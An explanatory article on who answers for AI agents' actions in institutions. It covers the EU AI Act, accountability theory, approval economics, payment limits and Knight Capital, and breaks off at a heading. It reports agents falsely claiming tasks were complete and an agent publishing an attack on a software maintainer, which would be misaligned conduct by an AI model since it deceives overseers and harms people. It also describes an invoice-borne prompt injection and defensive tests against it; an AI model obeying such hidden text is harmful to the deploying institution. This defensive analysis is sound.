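# Human accountability for AI agents in hospitals, courts and financial firms

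## AI agents, institutions and the meaning of accountability

Human accountability for AI agents concerns who must answer for what the agents do. An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that plans steps and takes actions through software tools, with limited human direction. Institutions are giving agents work that has legal, medical and financial effects, and people and organisations remain answerable for it. Accountability here means the duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

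An agent usually involves several parties. A developer trains the AI model. A vendor, sometimes the same company, sells a product built on the model. The deployer is the institution that uses the product, such as a bank, a hospital or a court. The deployer builds an oversight layer around the agent, made up of the people, rules, software checks and records it uses to direct the agent and answer for the agent's actions.

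### From advice to action

A model that only gives advice produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. If a clerk asks such a model whether a bill is due, nothing happens until the clerk acts. An agent with access to the payment system can pay the bill itself. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article about halting AI systems, attributes the difference to direct access to tools such as code, file systems, web browsers and outside services. The tools also limit what an agent can do. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 such tools, gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a dedicated tool, gives a browser tool login details, or gives a code tool access keys.

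An AI agent usually consists of a language model that selects the next step, a set of tools, a long-term memory and often some internal checks, according to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026). Ordinary software connects these parts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this software the harness and describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, an agent preparing a quarterly report might read customer records, query a financial database, fetch competitors' figures from the web, draw charts and email the result, with the model selecting each step. An older workflow program would call the same services in a fixed order. The OECD explains in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* that the related phrase "agentic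 AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a longer task.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, distinguishes autonomy (how much an agent does without a person) from capability (how well it does it), and notes that most agents are not fully autonomous. An agent's autonomy depends largely on its configuration, so a deployer can set it differently for each kind of action. For example, the same agent may need approval to send money but not to read an invoice. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without prior approval while a person monitors it and can intervene.

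Definitions of AI agents differ in how much autonomy they require. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme, reserves the term "autonomous AI agent" for systems that can act without approval at every step, while the scale in *The Law of Stop* starts with tools that only propose an action. The broader definition works better for questions of accountability, because a deployer can often change a setting to let a system carry out the actions it previously only proposed.

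### Why nobody can inspect an agent line by line

A conventional payment program contains a written instruction for every decision it makes. If it holds back an invoice, an auditor can find the line that compares the amount with a limit. An engineer can also read an agent's harness, its permissions and the deployer's written instructions. But the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, which the developer's training process adjusted gradually as the model worked through enormous quantities of examples. None of these numbers is a written rule such as "refuse duplicate invoices", so an auditor could read them all and still not know what the model would do with the next invoice. The European Commission, in its overview *AI Act*, accepts that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system took a particular action, and that this makes it hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly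 disadvantaged.

The same request may also lead an agent to take different steps. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it uses those probabilities to choose one, usually with some randomness. Because each step builds on the result of the one before, a small early difference between two runs can lead to entirely different sequences of actions. Kaptein and colleagues have seen sequences that range from a handful of steps to thousands. They conclude that nobody can verify an agent's behaviour in advance, because there is no single behaviour to verify. They are right that certainty is impossible, but weaker assurances are still available. A tester can run an agent many times and estimate how often it goes wrong, and an agent without access to the payment system cannot pay anyone.

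A reviewer has to look at the sequence of an agent's actions, not only at each action separately. Reading a customer database may be harmless, and so may emailing an outside address, but an agent that does the first and then the second may have leaked the data.

### Four meanings of responsibility

When people ask who was responsible for a mistake, they may mean any of four things. Causal responsibility belongs to anyone whose conduct contributed to the outcome. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise, and usually depends on what a person knew, should have known and could have done. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct and face the consequences.

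Causal responsibility, blame, legal liability and the duty to explain can fall on different people. Suppose a pharmacist hands out tablets from a bottle that the manufacturer mislabelled, and a patient falls ill. The pharmacist helped to cause the illness, but few would blame someone who had no way of noticing the error. The manufacturer may be liable to the patient, and the pharmacist may still have to explain to a professional regulator what checks the pharmacy made.

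AI agents increase the number of parties involved in a task. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026. It describes tasks that pass through a model, connecting software, a search system, third-party tools and users' data, which different parties maintain. As the agent plans, delegates and revises, it becomes harder to identify who controlled a given decision. Existing law assigns duties to particular roles and sectors, which may not match the path a task takes through those components. For instance, EU data-protection law makes the organisation that controls personal data responsible for complying with the law's principles and for being able to demonstrate compliance.

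Jenkins and colleagues also say that a person overseeing an agent needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. This is expert judgement that the workshop did not test, but it offers a reasonable standard of fairness. An employee who lacked the information or authority to stop a payment may be formally accountable for it without deserving blame.

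### One invoice from request to remedy

As an invented example of how duties are divided, suppose a hospital group uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The finance director has limited the agent to approved suppliers and bank accounts already on file, and lets it pay up to €10,000 without approval. A larger amount is an approval trigger, a condition that sends an action to a person before it takes effect. A supplier of surgical gloves sends an invoice for €18,400.

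| Step | What happens | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The supplier emails the invoice. The agent has a standing instruction to pay valid invoices by their due date. | The supplier for the invoice's accuracy; the finance director for the instruction |
| Plan | The agent finds the purchase order, the delivery note and the agreed price, then proposes payment. On another run it might search old correspondence first. | The hospital group for choosing an agent for this work; the vendor, to the group, for the product's performance |
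| Permission check | Ordinary software outside the model compares the supplier, bank account and amount with the limits. | The finance director for the limits; the head of IT for the software that applies them |
| Human approval | The amount exceeds €10,000, so the accounts manager sees the documents and approves the payment. | The accounts manager |
| Payment | The harness sends the instruction, and the bank transfers the money. | The hospital group for the instruction; the bank for carrying it out correctly |
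| Record | The system saves the documents, the steps, the approval and the times in an audit trail, a time-ordered record from which someone else can reconstruct what happened and on whose authority. | The head of IT; the vendor for any logs it holds |
| Later review | An internal auditor samples the month's payments and finds that the group had already paid for these gloves under another invoice number. | The auditor, to the board's audit committee |
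| Remedy | The group recovers the money, and the finance director adds a better check for duplicates. | The finance director, to the board |

The supplier's second invoice, the agent's failure to match it with the first and the manager's approval all helped to cause the loss. Whether the manager deserves blame depends on what the approval screen showed. If it listed the earlier payment, the manager missed something visible. If it showed only a matching order and delivery note, whoever designed the screen is more at fault. The supplier must return the money that the group did not owe, and the group may have a contractual claim against the vendor. Regardless of who is at fault, the finance director has to explain the episode to the board. An invoice of €9,000 would not have needed the manager's approval, so the finance director would have had to justify the approval limit, and whoever monitors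 the agent would have had to explain why nobody intervened.

The right-hand column shows how the group itself allocates duties, but a court might divide liability differently. The law firm Linklaters (2026) lists authority to bind, transaction authorisation and anti-fraud controls among the legal questions that payment agents raise.

### The EU AI Act's high-risk category

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans some uses of AI. Among the systems it permits, those it classes as high-risk carry the most extensive duties, including human oversight and log-keeping. These duties fall on the "provider", usually the vendor, and on the deployer. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, or because it is part of a product already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

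Both routes to high-risk status apply in hospitals. An AI medical device is high-risk when an independent assessor, known as a notified body, must approve it. That means roughly Class IIa and above in the EU's device classes, according to an explanation quoted by RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. Devices that a hospital makes for its own use fall outside this rule, according to a summary of official guidance on the legal news site Mondaq. Annex III, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, separately covers emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, adds systems that assess eligibility for public healthcare benefits.

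In lending, the category includes systems that evaluate a natural person's creditworthiness or set a credit score, even if a credit agency produces the score and another company uses it. Fraud detection is exempt, and the European Commission also gives software that only monitors existing loans as an example of an exempt system.

In courts, whether an AI system is high-risk depends on how close its work is to the judge's own. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* treats a system as high-risk if it drafts the reasoning of a judgment or suggests how the law applies to the facts of a case. It excludes systems that transcribe hearings, assign cases by workload or check that a party has paid the court fee.

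None of these uses covers paying suppliers. The nearest official example is a system that assesses companies' claims for reimbursement of costs. The European Commission leaves such systems out of the public-benefits heading because no natural person is claiming. On that reasoning, the invoice agent is not high-risk. It could become high-risk if the hospital group also had it do other work, such as ranking emergency patients. Dividing that work into small steps would probably not change the classification. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, in its draft guidance, the Commission considers an agent's linked actions together where they serve a high-risk purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that a final version will follow consultation, so the classification of borderline cases may still change.

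The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply. Most were originally due to start in August 2026, the date Kaptein and colleagues gave in March. Linklaters mentioned December 2027 when the delay was only a proposal. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the delay law on 27 July 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, emergency triage and help with judicial decisions, and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, including medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates.

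Legislators blamed the postponement on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard for high-risk systems by the time of the update.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are also exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly, so a private bank could keep running an unaltered credit-scoring system after December 2027 without meeting them. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. The high-risk duties do not apply to the invoice agent on any of these dates, and the hospital group answers for the agent's payments under contract law, payment rules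 and its own financial controls.

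## Why institutions keep a person answerable

In the invoice example, the finance director answers to the board and the hospital group answers to its supplier. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation of this kind, between an "actor" that must answer and a "forum" that hears the answer. An actor can be an individual or an organisation, and a forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor, a parliament or a professional tribunal.

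The relation usually has three stages. The actor tells the forum what it did and why, the forum asks questions, and the forum passes judgement. The actor may then face consequences, such as a fine, dismissal, bad publicity or the reversal of its decision. For Bovens, the actor must be obliged to come forward, and consequences must be possible even if none follow. A bank that publishes a report about its agents is transparent, but it is not yet accountable unless a specific person or body can question it about the report and act on the answers.

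### An agent's account of its own conduct

An agent can take part in the first two stages. If an auditor asks an agent why it paid an invoice, the agent will list the documents it used, give its reasons and answer further questions. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) sets out a research programme for agents that give accounts, demand them from other agents and use these exchanges to improve.

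An AI agent's account of its actions may be wrong. A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) concludes that such explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that they help people predict what a model will do, but an explanation can do that without correctly identifying what caused a particular action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which agents reported tasks as complete when the underlying systems showed that they were not.

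People, like AI systems, give false accounts, and a forum can check both against records. The larger difference is in the consequences. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, point out that nobody can sue or imprison an AI system. A computer science professor they interviewed compared AI systems to pets, saying, "If a dog bites you, you are not going to sue the dog." The victim sues the owner instead. An agent can be retrained or shut down, but its operator makes that decision and bears the cost, so the operator is the actor in Bovens's sense.

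Nguyen and colleagues also examine a case involving an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source system. The agent proposed a change to the software library matplotlib, then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer who rejected it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments sided with the agent. The agent had accounts on several websites under a human-seeming identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify its operator, so the public had no one to hold responsible for the attack.

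### The reasons, tested

The law places duties on people and organisations. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI system yet has legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists bills in twelve American states that ban legal personhood for AI, declare AI non-conscious or make related provisions. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025) describes a bill that would prevent AI systems from owning property or bearing liability.

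Institutions name a person or a company as answerable because of current law, which legislatures could change. Legislatures already treat companies as legal persons. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a similar status for AI agents, the "A-corp", which a court could hold responsible without identifying which of its shifting components caused the harm. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) objects that a company's decisions ultimately come from people, and that personhood for AI could produce "responsibility without retribution". Whether that objection succeeds depends on why the law requires a responsible party.

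Institutions grant licences and offices to people. Nguyen and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher John Searle, compare accountability to a company directorship, which expertise alone can't confer because the position exists only under an institution's rules. A medical licence certifies a doctor's competence, and a disciplinary tribunal can take it away. An examiner could test an agent's competence too, perhaps on far more cases than any doctor sees in an examination. But if a tribunal withdrew the agent's licence, the people who had chosen to use the agent would keep their own licences.

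**Deterrence.** A sanction deters only someone who can anticipate it and act differently. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that an agent with property would have something to lose. Nguyen and colleagues consider agents inherently unable to understand or experience punishment. They may be right, but companies do not feel remorse either, and fines still influence them because owners lose money and managers lose their jobs. A fine on an agent's own fund would similarly work by influencing whoever had financed the fund and could change the agent. Deterrence is therefore a reason to sanction people who can change how the agent works, while punishing a junior employee without that power would achieve little.

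An injured person needs compensation, but the money does not have to come from a human being. If the law made agents liable but gave them no assets, victims could win in court and collect nothing, as *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance. Its model is the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave could trade with and that capped the owner's liability. Such a fund could pay small claims, but the cap would leave victims to bear part of any larger loss unless someone else was also liable. The need for compensation is a good reason to have a solvent organisation or an insurer behind the agent, but it does little to justify pursuing an individual employee, who could rarely pay.

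People affected by a decision may want to challenge it and get it changed. Suppose a hospital's agent cancels a patient's appointment because it has the wrong address. Another agent could handle the complaint and restore the appointment, probably faster than a member of staff. But if the patient objects to the hospital's rule for cancelling appointments, the complaint has to reach someone with authority over that rule. Baum and colleagues argue that an affected person still has a right to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent based its decision on. The hospital can still explain why it used the agent for this work and what precautions it took.

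The glove supplier needs a customer that it can hold to an order, and that can pay and will still exist when the bill is due. It has little interest in which employee configured the agent. *From Slaves to Synths?* argues that AI can take part in commerce without a new form of legal personhood. The invoice example fits that view, because the hospital group owes the money whoever or whatever sends the payment.

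Some of these reasons call for holding an organisation accountable, and others for holding particular people within it accountable. Bovens describes the choice as a response to the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of telling who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, which avoids this difficulty and suits compensation and promises. It can also hold the person at the top to account, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Bovens considers the last option the most morally adequate, and it also best suits deterrence and professional discipline.

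### Answering for an action and approving it

A person can answer for an agent's action without having approved it beforehand. Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, while control also includes orders and limits set in advance. Approval is a form of control. It can make another person answerable, as it did the accounts manager in the invoice example, but the finance director answers for the limits with or without it. An employee may also approve hundreds of actions without ever having to explain one.

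Baum and colleagues discuss an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. If the head approved every reply, delegating would save little time. They propose that the head instead set the agent's purposes, its limits and when it should refer a matter back, then inspect its work and revise those instructions.

Suppose the agent nevertheless sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues argue that the head still owes the manuscript's author an explanation, even if the head did nothing wrong. They call this strict moral answerability. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable for what they did only if they had an opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply that the head had an earlier opportunity, when choosing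 precautions against leaks. Owing an explanation does not imply blame, because the explanation may justify or excuse the head's conduct. The argument is persuasive for harms that someone's role requires them to guard against, and Baum and colleagues limit their claim to those. It does not determine who should pay for the harm.

Institutions already hold people answerable for actions they did not personally approve. *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* (Finn, Stringer and Nakvi) notes, for example, that Britain's rules for senior managers in finance have never required them to perform every activity themselves.

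Most of the reasons for answerability do not require a person to approve an agent's action beforehand. A court can order compensation for a payment that nobody reviewed, and a supplier can enforce an order that an agent placed alone. The case for prior approval is stronger when the harm is irreversible, because compensation cannot undo a death and a successful challenge comes too late for a patient who has already had the wrong operation. Decisions that the law assigns to a particular office are another exception. If the law requires a judge to decide a case, a judge who lets an agent decide it cannot put that right by explaining the choice afterwards.

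### How many agents act without approval

For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a joint survey published on 26 October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked firms how much autonomy they give their agents. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to do so within a year.

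| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

Nearly half of the firms therefore let agents act within rules that people have set, while only about two firms reported broad autonomy. Few firms use agents for the most consequential work. According to DIGIT, no more than 9% had agents making trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers, or planned to in the coming year. These are shares of firms, so they do not show what proportion of agents act without approval, or what proportion of agents' actions are taken without it.

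The autonomy figures in the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), are not comparable with the later survey's because they covered all kinds of AI and counted individual uses. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 55% of those uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The matching 2% figures in the two surveys are a coincidence and do not show that autonomy stayed the same.

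The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, reports a much higher figure. In June 2026 it found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The gap is probably due largely to differing definitions. An agent that pays small invoices within fixed limits is autonomous in an everyday sense, but the British regulators would class it as one that follows preset rules.

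### The case against requiring approval

Approval takes time, and the work grows with the number of actions. Industry participants have told the Bank of England that the human-in-the-loop model is breaking down as regulated firms use more AI (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down*). Reviewers also miss errors and sometimes block correct actions.

A simple calculation can show when approval is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance that an action the agent proposes is wrong, *d* the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, and *L* the loss from a wrong action that goes ahead. Let *c* be the cost of one review, *f* the share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks, and *D* the cost of each such mistake. On average, approval saves money when

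*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D*

Suppose, using invented figures, that the hospital group's agent gets one payment in 200 wrong and each error loses €2,000. The reviewer catches 60% of the errors, so each review prevents €6 of loss on average. A review costs €2 of staff time. The reviewer also blocks one correct payment in 500, and each blocked payment incurs €50 in late fees, which adds about 10 cents per review. Approval is worthwhile here because it costs €2.10 and saves €6. If the reviewer caught only 20% of the errors, each review would save €2, slightly less than it costs.

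Approval can also give false reassurance. Baum and colleagues cite research suggesting that a human in the loop can make a decision look legitimate even when that person did not really control it. An institution might then blame the reviewer for an error they had little chance of noticing.

Some approval requirements may protect a profession more than the public. If only a lawyer may approve a routine document prepared by an agent, lawyers keep the fee whether or not their review improves the document. Lawyers may reply that they spot errors others would miss and that clients can complain to a professional body about a careless lawyer. Comparing error rates with a lawyer, a trained non-lawyer and no reviewer would test the first claim. The second is a good reason to have a lawyer answer for the service, but the lawyer could do that by setting the agent's limits and checking samples of its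 work.

### If agents become more reliable

Routine approval would be harder to justify if the agent in the example made an error in one payment in 2,000 instead of one in 200. Each review would still cost €2.10 but would prevent only 60 cents of loss on average, so approval would be worthwhile only where an error could cost about €7,000 or more. Greater reliability is therefore a reason to require fewer approvals and to concentrate them on actions that could do serious or irreversible harm.

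If agents reliably outperformed licensed professionals at a task, competence would no longer justify a licensing rule that reserves the task for those professionals. Deterrence would matter less often, because there would be fewer careless errors to deter. Someone would still need an incentive to test the agent honestly and to withdraw it if its performance declined. An institution that relies on its agent's low error rate must also be able to show a forum how it measured that rate.

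People would need compensation less often, but anyone who was injured would need it just as much. Suppliers would still want a customer they could hold to an order, and the law would still place its duties on people and organisations until legislators changed it.

Someone would still need to hear challenges, because people also dispute decisions that an agent made exactly as instructed. If a hospital tells its agent to prioritize patients who are likely to recover quickly, a patient who moves down the list may consider the policy unfair even if the agent applies it without a single mistake. A lower error rate would not address that complaint. The hospital's managers chose the policy, so they have to defend it or change it.

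## Limits on what an agent may do

A manager who does not approve each action must decide beforehand what the agent may do. Staff turn that decision into settings, and software checks each proposed action against them.

### From a named owner to a permitted action

The institution first names an owner, a person who is accountable for the agent. JPMorganChase's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a July 2026 reply to a Financial Stability Board consultation, extends this ownership to the agent's approved use, its controls and the material actions it takes. In the invoice example, the owner is the finance director.

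The IT department then gives the agent its own identity. If the agent logged in as the accounts manager, nobody could tell from the records which payments the manager had made, and cutting off the agent would lock the manager out too. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) want access systems to distinguish agents from people and link each agent to the user it acts for. Their concept paper for the US standards institute NIST drew more than 600 responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a demonstration project.

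Next, the owner defines the task and grants only the permissions it requires. Common permission systems can express only some of these limits. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one program access to another, uses labels such as "files.read". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that such a label does not specify the purpose, the relevant documents, the permitted recipients, the number of uses or when the task ends. The institution has to set those conditions separately.

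The permission also needs an expiry date. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by AI agents, recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task. Paying invoices is an ongoing task, so the finance director could renew the permission every three months and check each time whether the agent still needs all of it.

Software outside the model checks each consequential action before it takes effect. Muruaga (2026) explains in *Bounded Agents* that an instruction such as "always ask before deleting" does not give the same protection, because the model may ignore it. For example, a fraudster could hide text in an invoice telling the agent to disregard its instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. The software blocks any payment over the agent's limits even if the model follows the hidden text.

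Muruaga tested such checks by assuming that an attacker already controlled the model, and inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks, the checks reduced the success rate of attempts to leak data from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of task, to zero. Comparing actions with the declared task reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The checks took less than a millisecond, but they blocked some legitimate work, which lowered the agents' performance on their proper tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

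### What a signed delegation record proves

An owner can put the agent's authority into a digitally signed record. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, describes one format, which Dalugoda's employer, the security company Helixar, publishes. The record contains:

- an identifier, the times of issue and expiry, and the working session it belongs to;
- the identity of the person who gave the authority;
- a plain-language statement of what that person authorised, with the class of data involved and, optionally, the permitted tools and the maximum number of handovers;
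- an entry for each handover to an agent, with the time and a summary of the intended action;
- the signatures.

The issuer's software signs the record by combining its contents with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone changes "€10,000" to "€100,000", the check fails. Each handover's signature also covers the earlier entries, so changing an earlier entry invalidates every later signature.

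A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed those exact words, but not that the finance director read or understood them, or that the right person still held the key. In the first version of HDP the issuer's key signs every handover, so an entry shows that the issuer recorded the handover but not that the named agent made it. An agent can also record a misleading summary of what it is about to do, and the signature will still be valid.

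An HDP record does not enforce the limits it states. If a record limits payments to €10,000, a payment of €50,000 can still go through unless other software checks it against the limit. *AGENTCAP* (2026) proposes a design that both records limits and enforces them. A signed token fixes the agent, the action, the expiry time and the starting budget. Before each action, a gateway checks whether the owner has revoked the token and how much of the budget remains. The gateway is necessary because the token's signed contents do not change as the budget is used. HDP has no central list of revoked records and relies on early expiry, by default 24 hours after issue. If a finance director issued a record in the morning and withdrew the authority at noon, a system that checked only the signature and expiry time could continue to accept the record until the next morning.

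The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Dalugoda cites, found that only one of thirty deployed agent systems cryptographically signed its requests.

### The invoice agent's rules

The hospital group's agent may pay approved suppliers only at accounts already on file, so a fraudster who emails an invoice with a new account number gains nothing unless someone also changes the supplier file.

An agent that pays suppliers must not be able to change their bank details, because it could then send the money anywhere. Muruaga's system can prohibit a combination of actions while allowing each one separately, but it tracks them only within a single session, so an agent might change an account in one session and pay it in the next. It is safer to let the paying agent read the supplier file but not edit it, and to have an employee confirm any new account by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

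The finance director now adds a daily limit of €60,000 to the €10,000 ceiling on unapproved payments. Any payment that would exceed either limit goes to the accounts manager. AP2's *Payment Mandate* can include similar rules in signed form, such as a list of allowed payees, a range of amounts and a total budget. Companies that handle the payment can then check the rules without relying on the buyer's software.

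The last rule is a stop command. It should block new payments, cancel any that are waiting and revoke the agent's access. It has to work through the payment software because the model might not follow an instruction to stop. If the agent is stopped after the bank has sent a payment but before the agent has recorded it, the agent may pay again after a restart. Giving each payment a unique reference that the payment software accepts only once prevents this. JPMorganChase recommends that agents be able to pause, return to a known safe state or hand the work to a person.

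### How small payments defeat a ceiling

A ceiling on each payment does not limit the total an agent can spend, because it does not limit the number of payments. Under a €10,000 ceiling, a faulty agent could make forty payments of €9,500 in a morning and spend €380,000.

A cumulative limit does. Let *S* be the amount the agent has paid in the past 24 hours and *T* the daily total. The software allows a new payment *a* only if

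*a* ≤ *c* and *S* + *a* ≤ *T*

With a daily limit of €60,000, the first six payments of €9,500 go through, for a total of €57,000. The seventh would bring the total to €66,500, so the software sends it to the accounts manager. The daily limit also reduces how much the group can lose before anyone notices. If staff check the accounts only once a week, unapproved payments could still reach €420,000 between checks, which is a reason to set a weekly limit as well.

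How the software counts spending matters too. If the total reset at midnight, the agent could spend €60,000 just before and another €60,000 just after. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents' payments, uses rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals instead. Simultaneous payments can also exceed the limit. If €5,000 remains and the agent submits two payments of €4,000 at once, software that checks both before recording either will approve both, and the total will exceed the limit by €3,000. AESP checks each payment and reserves the money in a single step, so the second payment fails.

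An agent with a spending limit for each supplier also needs an overall limit. The payment company Dakota explains in its documentation that each new payee would otherwise bring a new budget, so customers must first set an overall limit. Such a limit is harder to enforce on card payments because no single shop sees everything an agent buys. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that makes several $70 purchases. The fourth may exceed the customer's monthly limit, although the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, proposes a shared service where the companies involved could look up the customer's instructions.

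Even a good daily total would miss a supplier that split its €18,400 glove invoice into two of €9,200. Each is below the €10,000 ceiling, and together they are far below the €60,000 daily total. To catch this, the software would have to add up all invoices for the same purchase order and apply the ceiling to the sum.

Agents can also overspend just by running, since developers charge for each use of a model. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 incidents in which agents exceeded their budgets. It recommends a spending cap at the model provider, which the customer's code cannot bypass, and finer limits for each agent.

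### The five-level clinical scale

A hospital can add up payments, but it has no comparable total for clinical actions. It can instead decide how much authority an AI system has over each kind of action. Liu and Liu propose five levels of authority in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2026). The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Name | Example for a patient taking a blood thinner |
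|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The system displays the latest blood test. |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends a lower dose, and the doctor writes the prescription. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the new prescription, which takes effect only if the doctor approves it. |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It changes the dose itself, within a range the clinic has set. |
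| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages the treatment over several months and adapts its approach as the patient's condition changes. |

Liu and Liu emphasize two boundaries. The first is between A1 and A2, where the system begins to prepare actions that software can carry out. A clinician must give explicit and informed approval for each action in each case, so a doctor who clicks "approve" without reading the order does not meet the standard. At A2, the doctor is accountable for approving a specific dose for a specific patient. The second boundary is between A2 and A3, where case-by-case approval ends. A clinician may not have considered the new dose before the patient receives it, and accountability depends more heavily on who chose the permitted range, decided which patients to include and monitors the results.

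The level applies to a specific action in a specific workflow, so one product can operate at several levels. By analogy, the invoice agent works at A2 for payments above €10,000 and at A3 for payments within its limits. Utah's draft rules for clinical AI make a similar distinction, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Under the draft, a system that acts before a clinician has reviewed its decision must follow an approved written protocol.

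For each use of a system, Liu and Liu want hospitals to record its permissions and operating conditions, and to justify its authority with evidence from the place where it works. If those conditions no longer hold, the hospital should lower the system's level or suspend it. Liu and Liu do not treat A4 as a goal, and say that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate. The scale is still a proposal and needs testing, including whether different assessors would give the same system the same level. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* also proposes reserving some tasks for doctors, such as high-stakes judgements that are hard to verify or could cause irreversible harm.

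### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because an automated system lacked adequate limits. The system was conventional software that engineers could read line by line. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

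Knight's order router, SMARS, divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

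In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused the switch that had turned Power Peg on.

When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own.

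Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. On average, the unwanted positions grew by more than $2 million a second, so nobody watching a screen could have enforced the limit in time.

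Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

### Automatic limits and a chief executive's signature

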